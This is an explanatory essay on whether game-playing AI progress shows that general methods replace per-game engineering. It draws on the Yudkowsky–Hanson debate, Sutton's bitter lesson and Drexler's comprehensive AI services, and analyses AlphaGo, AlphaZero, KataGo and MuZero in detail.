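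Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He answered that humans still took centuries to learn it. That is a fair point about Go's difficulty, but it doesn't settle how far the lesson extends. Every joseki follows from the rules, so a program with enough computing power can rediscover it. But as another reader pointed out, nobody can deduce facts about China from their own experience without hearing or reading what other people know. Some games also require knowledge that can't be derived from the rules, such as what will persuade an ally in Diplomacy.

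The premise about the market is weaker, because components did circulate, though for free. DeepMind bought none, but it used ideas that others had published, including a type of network called a ResNet, which Yudkowsky himself mentions. DeepMind then published its own methods, and David Wu built KataGo from them.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson had answered a similar argument in 2016, after Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo's progress as support for his side. Hanson wrote that a small team working in secret can make a great leap in one of a firm's products. He calls innovation "lumpy" when a few big advances supply much of the gain. Such advances are rare, and they are hard to notice across a whole nation because so many firms are making small improvements. A human-level AI would need to be competent at nearly all the mental tasks in an economy, so its range would be more like a nation's. A Go program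 has the range of an ordinary software product, and lumpy gains in a single product are not unusual.

In 2018 he compared AlphaGo Zero to a single big earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big ones happen. He said two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

How far he is right depends on whether people chose Go as the test in advance. Suppose each of 200 research problems has a 1% chance of a sudden leap on Hanson's view and a 5% chance on Yudkowsky's. The probability of at least one leap is then 87% on Hanson's view and almost 100% on Yudkowsky's, so hearing of one is very weak evidence for either view. But if everybody had agreed beforehand to watch Go, a leap there would be five times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's. The real case lies somewhere in between, because Go had been a landmark problem for decades, but people would also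 have treated a leap in some other field as important.

Hanson instead asked Yudkowsky's side for systematic evidence, in the form of a formal dataset of software projects and innovations showing that some group of AI programs stands out for its economic scope, its generality and the lumpiness of its gains. One could then estimate the chance that a single small team would end up with a large share of the most powerful AI. He later suggested a quicker check using citations. In most sciences, the distribution of citations among papers has nearly the same shape once you divide by the field's average. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated, and Hanson expected that they were not. He admitted that this check would fail if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size, because every field would then look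 alike.

Later research on language models bears on the question, though it covers only one kind of software. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the advances that let developers train a model to the same standard with less computing. They accounted for a total saving of 3,360-fold by 2023. Replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved 352-fold. A better rule for dividing computing between the size of a model and the amount of training data saved another 3.7-fold. Savings multiply, so the fair way to compare them is by logarithms:

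log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two advances therefore supplied 88% of the gain, so progress was highly concentrated. Yet *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited the Transformer with a saving of only about 7-fold out of 20,000-fold, or 20% on the same logarithmic scale. Much of the disagreement may come from measuring at different scales. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target became harder. Their figures for large models are extrapolated from small ones.

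Even a very large single advance need not put one laboratory far ahead. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and their competitors adopted it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013, finds Hanson entirely right that improvements to one AI project would spread to others. It also rates his view of the importance of computing power above Yudkowsky's. On the importance of human knowledge, it counts AlphaGo Zero partly in Yudkowsky's favor, but notes that GPT-4 learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. One commenter on the review thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better than Hanson at predicting how general AI architectures would be and how soon powerful AI would arrive.

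### Do general components suggest general ability?

Hanson responded to AlphaGo Zero by arguing that computer science has long had simple, general and superhuman tools. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than people do, and the same few methods serve thousands of purposes. All those tools together had not come close to human-level AI. Hanson welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but he saw no reason to think it was the last one anyone would need. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. His doubts about architecture applied to those large combinations.

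One reader thought Hanson was undervaluing the evidence. The reader argued that earlier programs had captured the structure of chess or Go through a complicated combination of parts, and that AlphaGo Zero's design had replaced some of those parts. Hanson replied that he was counting this as the difference between having N simple tools and having N + 1. The reader has the stronger argument about Go, because adding one tool doesn't usually make several others unnecessary.

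Another reader, who found Hanson's view more convincing than Yudkowsky's, named two findings that would change that: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems gaining capability without gaining complexity. Hanson agreed that this reasonably described the most relevant kind of evidence.

AlphaGo Zero is one data point in such a record, or perhaps the third or fourth if one includes image recognition and Atari games, where neural networks had also replaced more elaborate systems. The reader offered a rival explanation, however. Neural networks had only just become practical, and people try the simplest uses of a new technology first. If so, the complexity would return as researchers moved on to harder problems. For the trend to be real, a new insight would have to simplify the design each time researchers piled up variations on it,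 by letting the system learn those variations for itself.

Nobody in the exchange said how to measure complexity. AlphaGo Zero's learning procedure can be written in a modest amount of code, but its trained network contains millions of numbers adjusted in training, and no one designed its internal organisation. Hanson says in his 2019 essay *How Lumpy AI Services?* that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of structure and that much broader ones will need more. The complexity relevant to per-game engineering is what people have to build, and learned structure takes them little work.

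### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gives a reason to expect the simplification to continue. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin. The price of computing keeps falling exponentially, but researchers usually plan as if they'll always have the amount they have now, so they build in what they know about the problem. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying, but the improvement later levels off. The breakthrough then comes from scaling up search and learning, the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computing.

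His leading examples are games. In chess, most researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game when a simpler program based on massive search beat Kasparov. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and computer vision followed a similar course.

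The falling price of computing isn't enough to establish Sutton's lesson. Suppose that built-in knowledge is worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing, and that the price of computing halves every two years. A program without the knowledge will match the present strength of a program with it in a little under seven years. By then the program with the knowledge can also run on ten times the computing for the same price, so it is still ahead. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on his claim that human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using extra computing. He allows that building in knowledge and relying on computing need not conflict, but says that in practice they do.

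A calculation from the discussion of Yudkowsky's post shows why this premise matters. One reader had suspected that chess programs play best with no neural network at all. Within two months, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten the leading chess program, Stockfish. The reader then calculated that AlphaZero's chips had about 5,000 times the raw processing power of Stockfish's, or about 12 doublings. If each doubling of speed adds 20 rating points, Stockfish would gain about 240 points, enough to score 80% against its slower self. AlphaZero's score was slightly lower than that, so the general method may have won on hardware alone. But AlphaZero's chips are built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and Stockfish couldn't simply have moved onto them. For Sutton, a method is better because it can use the computing that exists.

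Sutton's argument is about knowledge of how to play and doesn't cover the interface or the simulator. He says that the program that beat Kasparov ran on special hardware and software. Search is a general method, but IBM built that machine to play chess. Needing more computation can even add engineering work, as when the Generals.io team rewrote the whole game to run on a GPU.

Large language models are an awkward case for the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel told Sutton that people cite his essay to justify making these models bigger. Sutton answered that the models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that Sutton repeated the argument in July 2026 and described a design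 called OaK, in which a system sets its own subproblems and learns skills for solving them. Sutton admitted that he can't build it yet.

Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, about the company they founded, describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If they're right, games are an unusually easy case for general methods, because a game's simulator leaves nothing out.

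Outside games, recent results in programming contests are what Sutton would predict. OpenAI's *o1-ioi* relied on strategies that people had designed for coding problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1-ioi's successor, o3, did better without them because it developed its own complex strategies through reinforcement learning.

A year later, developers were doing some of this work by hand again. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system built for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics that outscored every human contestant. Its developers selected problems, generated artificial training data and built a procedure for refining answers over several rounds. In their earlier experiments, five rounds of refinement raised a more general model's score from 304 to 502. Sutton could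 reply that such additions always help in the short term, and he may be right. But a competitor who wants to win this year will keep making them, even if a general method makes each one obsolete the next year.

### Could narrow services keep up?

Richard Ngo's main objection to CAIS, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

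Game-playing systems can't test the first half, since a Go program has no way to do harm, but they do bear on the second. Ngo accepts systems with parts but objects to requiring that people specify each part's job, or even understand it, because we aren't clever enough to know how the best systems divide up their work. AlphaGo's designers chose to keep the policy and value networks separate, and the stronger AlphaGo Zero merged them. DeepMind changed other things at the same time, so the improvement can't all be credited to the merger.

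Ngo also argues that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to put them in one system, especially one that can learn a new task as quickly as a person. He still thought AI services would probably replace humans in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system.

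Hanson's essay on lumpy services treats the choice between combining AI services and keeping them separate as a familiar question about firms. A company tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions, and to buy it when a simple contract will do. Without such reasons to be big, smaller is usually more efficient. He thinks Drexler's critics assume too readily that AI will be different. His rule also divides a game-playing system sensibly. Proposing moves and judging positions depend on the same reading of the board, so it makes sense to learn them together. The simulator only has to exchange moves and positions with the rest of the system, so it can stay a separate product.

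### From a general algorithm to a general agent

One participant in an online discussion of Drexler's report thought CAIS more likely than any single alternative, because it mostly extends past trends. But they conceded that CAIS would no longer be a stage on the way to general agents if researchers found "the one true learning algorithm", a single method good enough to learn anything. Someone would then build a general agent directly, because it could make a lot of money that services weren't already making.

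Another participant objected that being general and having goals are separate properties. If you replaced the learning algorithm in every service in Drexler's picture with the master algorithm, you would still have a collection of services. The first participant mostly agreed, so the concession depends on a prediction about what people would want to build, not on anything in the algorithm itself.

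AlphaGo Zero's method is also general only within limits. As a reader of Hanson's reply pointed out, the program has to see the full state of the game and choose from a manageable set of distinct moves. Unlike many board games, most jobs don't meet those conditions.

Building a general agent takes more than a better algorithm. Developers have to train one network on many tasks, which DeepMind did not do with AlphaZero, and the network has to learn them all well, without getting worse at one as it improves at another. Developers also have to give the system goals that last beyond a single task and the means to pursue them. OpenAI got a long way with the first two steps by training GPT-4 on text about almost everything. GPT-4's breadth came from the choice of data as much as from the algorithm, since the same kind of network trained only on records of Go games would have learned only about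 Go.

The general-methods reading doesn't depend on most of these steps. It could be true even if every trained system played only one game and had no goals outside it. Yudkowsky and Sutton could therefore be right about the engineering even if Drexler was right about the products.

### Five questions that divide the readings

The disagreement over per-game engineering comes down to five questions that the record of individual systems can help to answer.

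1. Can developers remove game knowledge without making the system weaker? Yudkowsky and Sutton both need the answer to be yes. How much a yes is worth depends on what people still have to supply.

2. Does one algorithm carry over to new games? If a team can move to another game with a few small changes, the marginal effort is low and the general-methods reading gains. If each move takes months of adjustment, the algorithm is general mainly on paper.

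3. Does the work return in complex games? Go is a favourable case, with everything in view and a clear winner. If long games with many players bring back shaped rewards and scripted behaviour, Hanson's complicated combinations look more typical than AlphaGo Zero. Sutton would expect later systems to shed them again, so successors matter as much as the first system to succeed.

4. Do hidden information and language need separate parts? Ngo's argument implies that a single system trained as a whole should eventually beat one with divisions that people chose. Drexler's argument from specialisation favours separate parts where the skills have little in common.

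5. Who does the work that remains? Drexler's prediction that human roles will shift depends on the answer. If AI systems now write the simulators and interfaces, human effort per game could fall almost to nothing even though no general algorithm has made the engineering unnecessary.

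## How much Go knowledge could be removed: AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind removed nearly all the human Go knowledge from its program, and tests in its papers show how much several pieces of that knowledge had added to the program's strength. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, used human knowledge in three places: the games it imitated, the features in its input, and the patterns it used for playing out games quickly.

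### What people put into AlphaGo

AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict moves from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server. According to the AlphaGo paper by Silver and colleagues, this stage took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. Improving the network through self-play then took a day, and training the value network took another week, so imitating people took most of the training time.

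The network's input was a stack of 48 grids, each the size of the board. Three of them marked the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points, and eight recorded how recently each stone had been played. Others counted a group's liberties, the empty points next to it (a group with none left comes off the board), or the stones that a move would capture or expose to capture. Two grids marked moves that would win or escape a ladder. Another marked legal moves that did not fill the player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive.

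Only the ladder and eye grids clearly count as knowledge under the rulebook test, because a program can work out liberties and captures from the rules. However, someone still had to know that counting liberties would be useful.

The patterns belonged to the rollout policy, a fast player that finished games during the search. The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, too slow to play hundreds of moves at the end of every simulated line. The rollout policy took 2 microseconds. It looked at the 3-by-3 square around a possible move, a 12-point diamond around the previous move, and a few hand-made features for common-sense play. Its weights were learned from 8 million positions from human games, and it predicted only 24.2% of expert moves. Silver and colleagues note that the best Go programs of the time used more hand-made knowledge in their rollouts.

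Much of the remaining work was software engineering, and little of it was specific to Go. The search had to keep 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs busy at once. A larger version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, with one machine holding the search tree and sending positions to the rest. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

### Testing the features and the rollouts

The policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves with all its features and 55.7% with only the board and the move history. The best result from any other research group was 44.4%. The first two figures come from networks of different sizes, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the hand-made features. In a fuller table in the paper, which allows a comparison at equal size, dropping the features lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 54.7%, and the share of games won with AlphaGo's search fell from 50% to 34%. Silver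 and colleagues remark that small gains in accuracy made large differences in playing strength.

The remark holds only if the extra accuracy doesn't slow the search. To reach 57.0%, DeepMind averaged the network's answers over eight rotations and reflections of the board. The averaging took 55 milliseconds a position instead of about 5, and a version of AlphaGo that used it won 5% of its games against the standard version.

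Removing the move history as well did much more damage, cutting accuracy to 47.6% and the share of wins to 15%. This plain record of the game therefore helped AlphaGo more than all the hand-made features together.

DeepMind also tested the two ways of judging a position. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
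|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts together | 2,890 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Value network only | 2,177 |
| Best earlier program, Crazy Stone | 1,929 |

AlphaGo combined a value network, which estimated the result of strong play, with rollouts, which played weaker moves but reached an exact final score. This combination won at least 95% of its games against the other versions. Removing the rollouts lowered AlphaGo's rating by over 700 Elo points, yet AlphaGo Zero soon played far better without any. Removing a part therefore shows how much it contributes to one design, not whether a better design would need it.

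Human knowledge also helped AlphaGo's search, which worked better with the network that imitated people than with a copy that self-play had made stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero, the program that Yudkowsky used as evidence for simple architectures, used no human games, rollouts or hand-made features. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it learned. Its single network takes the stones on the board and the recent history as input, and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The network's weights start out random, so its early moves make no sense.

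Training repeats a loop. The program plays a game against itself, running 1,600 simulated lines before each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, because it looks ahead, and its visit counts give a second, better set of probabilities. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. DeepMind's training program then adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the actual result, and the improved network guides the next round of searches. The quantity it reduces is

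l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result for the player to move, +1 or −1, and v is the network's forecast of it. p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the probability the search gave it. The last term penalises large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

In an invented position with three legal moves, the network gives the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search, after looking ahead, gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The middle term of the formula is then about 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the network also forecast v = 0.2 and the player lost, the first term would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. A forecast of −0.1 would have cut it to 0.81. Over millions of positions, training adjusts the network in small steps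 to bring its probabilities closer to the search's and its forecasts closer to the games' results.

This loop needs no human teacher, because the search always plays slightly better than the network, and the network learns by copying it. The only outside information is the result of each game. The loop also deals with the problem of variety, because the network learns the probabilities the search gives to all the moves, not just its top move.

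After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After three days, it beat that version 100–0, using one machine with 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48. During training it discovered many of the standard corner sequences for itself, and later tended to choose variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

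For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on human games. This network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, and at first it also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

### How much of the gain came from removing knowledge

The 100–0 result combines the effect of removing human knowledge with the effects of a better architecture and learning method, which DeepMind introduced at the same time. An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, helps to separate these effects. It had the new network design, learning algorithm and search, but it kept the hand-made features and rollouts and began by imitating human games. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

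| Version | Human games, features and rollouts? | New network design and learning method? | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | No | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | Yes | 5,185 |

The rating rose by 1,446 points from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. The program gained 1,119 of those points, or 77%, while it still had its human knowledge, and the other 327 came when that knowledge was removed. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero also had a larger network than the three-day version, so some of the 327 points may be due to scale. The safest conclusion is that removing the knowledge did no harm and that better general methods produced most of the improvement.

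A separate experiment shows where some of that improvement came from. DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of self-play games, varying only the design. Switching to a residual network, a design developed for image recognition, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, even though it made the system slightly worse at predicting expert moves. This is better evidence for Ngo's view than the comparison between whole programs, because it isolates the effect of merging. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain from merging partly to faster computation but mostly to the network having to learn one description of the board that serves both purposes.

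The simpler design also needed fewer people for some jobs. The paper credits four of its 17 authors with the search, half as many as for AlphaGo. Software chose the search settings, the kind of task Drexler expected people to automate. But seven people worked on the framework for testing the program, up from four. One of them was Fan Hui, a professional player whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, so the project still used a professional's judgement after DeepMind had removed it from the program.

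### From Go to chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network. A pattern of stones means much the same thing anywhere on the board, a stone's situation depends mostly on what is near it, and every move places a stone on a point. Chess, by contrast, has pawns that move in one direction, queens that can cross the board in a single turn, and draws. Shogi players can put captured pieces back into play. If AlphaGo Zero's method had relied on features of Go, it should have played both games poorly.

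DeepMind made few changes to turn it into AlphaZero. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues list four:

- The network forecasts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, so that draws count.
- Training no longer uses rotated and reflected boards, because chess and shogi aren't symmetrical.
- The latest network generates all the self-play games. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current one.
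- The search settings stay the same for all three games, except that the random noise that encourages exploration depends on how many legal moves a game usually offers.

Two of these changes simplified the system, and they applied to Go as well. AlphaZero therefore did not use Go's symmetry, a useful fact about the game, but it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

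AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. In shogi it beat Elmo, the computer world champion, 90–8 with two draws. Stockfish's developers had built in piece values, pawn structure, king safety and many rules about which moves to skip, and had refined them by hand and by automatic tuning. AlphaZero used none of this. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and used its network to choose which lines to examine.

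Silver and colleagues thought some of the discarded chess techniques would probably make AlphaZero stronger, but left them out to study pure self-play.

### What people still supplied

The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers each list the knowledge that remained. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes its list as what somebody would have to replace to teach the program another game, which makes the list unusually good evidence of how much extra work each new game would take.

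The largest item is an exact copy of the rules, which gives the search a perfect simulator of what each move will do. MuZero later learned its own substitute for this simulator to use in the search. Human Go players usually stop early and agree on which stones are dead before they score the game. A program can't do this with itself, so DeepMind trained on a version of the rules that a computer can apply without judgement.

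People also designed the encodings of the board and the moves, which seem to have needed less care than one might expect. When DeepMind replaced its structured encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, the final result was almost the same and training was only slightly slower. The remaining items, a limit on the length of games and the typical number of legal moves, were minor.

The lists leave out the hardware because it isn't knowledge. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 to train the network. The network for each type of game started from random weights, so the chess program reused the method from Go but nothing the Go network had learned.

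Someone who already has AlphaZero's code can add a board game by writing its rules and encoding, adjusting a couple of numbers and paying for the training, none of which requires being good at the game.

### KataGo and the price of leaving knowledge out

AlphaZero proved that a program can do without knowledge of good play, but not that it can do so with little compute. Wu (2019) tested this in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* with KataGo, which, like AlphaZero, starts from random play and sees no human games. KataGo became stronger than the final version of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo and about 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's main Go run.

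Wu made some changes that could help in any game and some that apply only to Go. To measure each change's effect, he trained KataGo for about two days without it and estimated how much longer that version would take to become as strong as the full version.

| Improvement | Kind | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep search on some turns, quick search on the rest | General | 1.37 times as long |
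| Forced exploration, later removed from the training target | General | 1.25 times |
| Summaries of the whole board inside the network | General | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
| Ladders, liberties and other Go features | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

Multiplied together, the general improvements save a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones 2.6, for a total of about 9.1. On a logarithmic scale the Go-specific share is

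log(1.65 × 1.55) / log(9.1) ≈ 0.43

so knowledge of Go supplied somewhat under half of the measured saving. The measured saving is itself much smaller than the fiftyfold difference from ELF OpenGo. Wu suspects that several techniques become more valuable in longer runs, and that the rest comes from infrastructure and implementation.

AlphaZero learns from one fact per game, who won. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show that the corner was the problem. KataGo's ownership target also makes it predict which player will own each point of the board at the end, so its training shows which points it misjudged. Wu's general principle is that when the result a network must predict is made up of smaller results, it helps to predict those too. This applies to other games, but somebody has to decide what the smaller results are in each one.

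Even the general improvements may need different settings for each game. Quick searches let KataGo finish more games in the same time, which matters in Go because games are long and each gives a single result. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training on limited hardware, cautions that the best way to divide computing in Go may not be the best in chess.

KataGo reached superhuman strength with relatively little compute, but improving further took much more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the 513 used for the original run. The later networks still had hand-engineered features.

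### What it cost others to repeat the work

DeepMind published its methods but not its code or its trained networks, so other groups had to rebuild the system. Their experience shows that an algorithm with a short description can still take a lot of work to reproduce.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used 2,000 GPUs and reached superhuman strength after nine days of a 16-day run. An earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, including Shin Jinseo. The professionals had unlimited time, while the program had 50 seconds a move.

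The team had to find several settings that DeepMind had left out of its papers. One was c, the constant that controls exploration in the search formula. They tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5, and 1.5 clearly worked best. Another was the temporary penalty that keeps parallel parts of a search from all examining the same line. Poor values cut the program's win rate from 50% to as little as 22%. Because GPUs ran these networks more slowly than TPUs, the team also had to run 32 self-play programs on each GPU to keep it fully used. This work was substantial, but almost none of it concerned Go. Other groups could reuse the results because Facebook released the code.

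Tian and colleagues also tested the network on 100 ladder positions and found that it kept making mistakes, even late in training. They suspect that this kind of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, is badly suited to a sequence that runs from one corner to another, and memorises particular cases instead. KataGo's developer gave his network the locations of ladders as an input.

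The other large replication, Leela Zero, used volunteers' GPUs instead of a data centre, and the project later produced a chess program too (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). According to Leela Zero's documentation, quoted in goodcoder666's *katac4*, recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. The training ran for several years, and Wu notes that bugs slowed the first 10–15% of it. He estimates that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

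One person can now rebuild AlphaGo. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, did so during a sabbatical. In a May 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, he says that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing. He attributes the change to AI that writes code. His project page, *AutoGo* (2026), compares the computing used for several programs. The table adds Wu's figures for AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, converted from years to hours.

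| Program | GPU- or TPU-hours |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 40,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 464,000 |
| AlphaZero (Go) | about 360,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | about 650,000 |
| KataGo | 12,000 |
| AutoGo | 3,000 (preliminary) |

The chips differ, and AlphaGo Zero's figure is an outside estimate because DeepMind never said how many machines generated its games. Still, computing rose roughly twelvefold when DeepMind removed the human games, features and rollouts, though the extra computing also produced a much stronger player. Better methods then reduced computing to below its original level.

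*AutoGo* reports that Jang's best model wins 77% of its games against the latest stable KataGo release. That model may not have learned from a blank slate, since Jang's page marks AlphaGo Zero and KataGo as having done so but not AutoGo. Jang wanted to find out whether six more years of progress in hardware and methods had made KataGo's special techniques unnecessary. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some of them can be removed and others remain very useful.

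### Does removing the knowledge make the system weaker?

Removing game-specific knowledge does not make a program weaker at Go, chess or shogi if its developers can pay for enough training. At a fixed budget it does, at least in Go, where training would take about 2.6 times as long without Wu's two Go-specific additions. If the price of computing halves every two years, leaving them out puts a developer less than three years behind. That is a serious handicap for someone with a few GPUs, though a small one for a large laboratory.

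Yudkowsky's argument requires only the first of these results, but Sutton's also requires that human knowledge make a method worse at using extra computing. The Go programs support him on knowledge of which moves humans play, but not on hints about what to look at. A network that copies human moves is trained to match human play, and self-play overtook it within a day. Wu found that predicting ownership still helped at the end of his test runs, when KataGo was playing at about professional level. KataGo's developers also kept the Go features through a training run 29 times as long as the first. A feature that marks ladders doesn't tell the network which move to play, so it doesn't limit how well the network can learn to use it.

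The success in removing Go knowledge is also less significant because DeepMind still had to supply the rules. These were quick to write because the rules of a board game fit into a small program that is exact and fast, and such a program can generate as many training games as the budget allows.

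## Whether one algorithm carries over to new games: MuZero and its successors

AlphaZero could move from Go to chess because its search could use an exact copy of either game's rules. Its successor, MuZero, searches without the rules. It learns a model of how moves change the game and uses that model to look ahead. DeepMind tested it on Go, chess, shogi and 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The Atari games are a better test of how widely the algorithm applies than a fourth board game would be, because the player watches a moving picture and usually collects points during play.

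### How MuZero looks ahead

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions, which DeepMind trains together:

- The representation function turns what the player has seen, such as recent screen images, into a "hidden state", which is a block of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action. It returns the next hidden state and the points it expects the action to earn immediately.
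- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value, its forecast of the final result or of the points still to come.

The hidden state does not have to resemble the board or the screen. DeepMind trains the functions only to predict action probabilities, values and rewards accurately, so the hidden state can leave out details that affect none of these, such as the colour of the background, without making the predictions worse.

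The search is close to AlphaGo's. At each step of a simulated line it follows the action with the highest value of

Q' + P × √(N_total) / (1 + N) × (1.25 + log((N_total + 19,653) / 19,652))

P, N and N_total are again the network's probability for the action, the visits to that action and the visits to all actions. The bracket stays very close to 1.25 in searches of this length. Q' is the action's average result, rescaled so that the lowest average in the search so far counts as 0 and the highest as 1. AlphaGo didn't need this step because the result of a Go game is always valued between −1 and +1. In Atari, a score may be 20 points in one game and 900,000 in another. Schrittwieser and colleagues could have entered each game's maximum score by hand, but they wanted to avoid adding game-specific knowledge.

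Here is one planning step in a shooting game, with invented numbers. The search has run four simulations from the current hidden state. Its lowest average so far is 20 points and its highest is 70.

| First action | P | N | Average result | Q' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 3 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.4 | 1 | 40 | 0.4 |

Left comes to 0.5 + 0.6 × 2/4 × 1.25 = 0.875, and right to 0.4 + 0.4 × 2/2 × 1.25 = 0.9, so the fifth simulation goes right. It reuses the hidden state and the reward of 0 points stored on an earlier visit, then picks firing, an action not yet tried from there. The dynamics function returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward of 10 points. The simulation stops there, and the prediction function estimates that 50 more points will follow. Ignoring a small discount on later points, this simulation is worth 0 + 10 + 50 = 60, which raises the average for going right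 from 40 to 50 and its Q' from 0.4 to 0.6. All of this happens in MuZero's learned model, before it acts in the real game. MuZero runs 50 such simulations before each Atari action and 800 before each board-game move, then chooses an action with probability proportional to its number of visits.

For training, DeepMind stores the games that MuZero plays. The training program picks a moment from a stored game, gives the representation function what the player had seen by then, and feeds the dynamics function the next five actions the player really took. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce

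l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c × ‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting moment, which has no reward term, and the five steps after it. The reward error compares predicted points with the points the game awarded. The policy error compares the network's probabilities with the search's, as in AlphaGo Zero, and the last term again discourages large values of the network's adjustable numbers. In board games the value error compares the forecast with the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target is

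z = u1 + γ × u2 + ... + γ⁹ × u10 + γ¹⁰ × ν

where u1 to u10 are the points from the next ten actions, ν is the search's own estimate of what follows them, and γ = 0.997 is the discount.

### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. DeepMind also tested both programs in Go with up to 10 seconds of search per move, about 100 times as long as in training. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, so MuZero's learned model supported far longer searches than those used in training.

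Researchers score Atari games on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median score across the 57 games was 2,041%. It beat R2D2, the best earlier algorithm, in 42 games and the human tester in 51. Searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain in Atari, which suggests that MuZero's Atari model was less accurate than its Go model.

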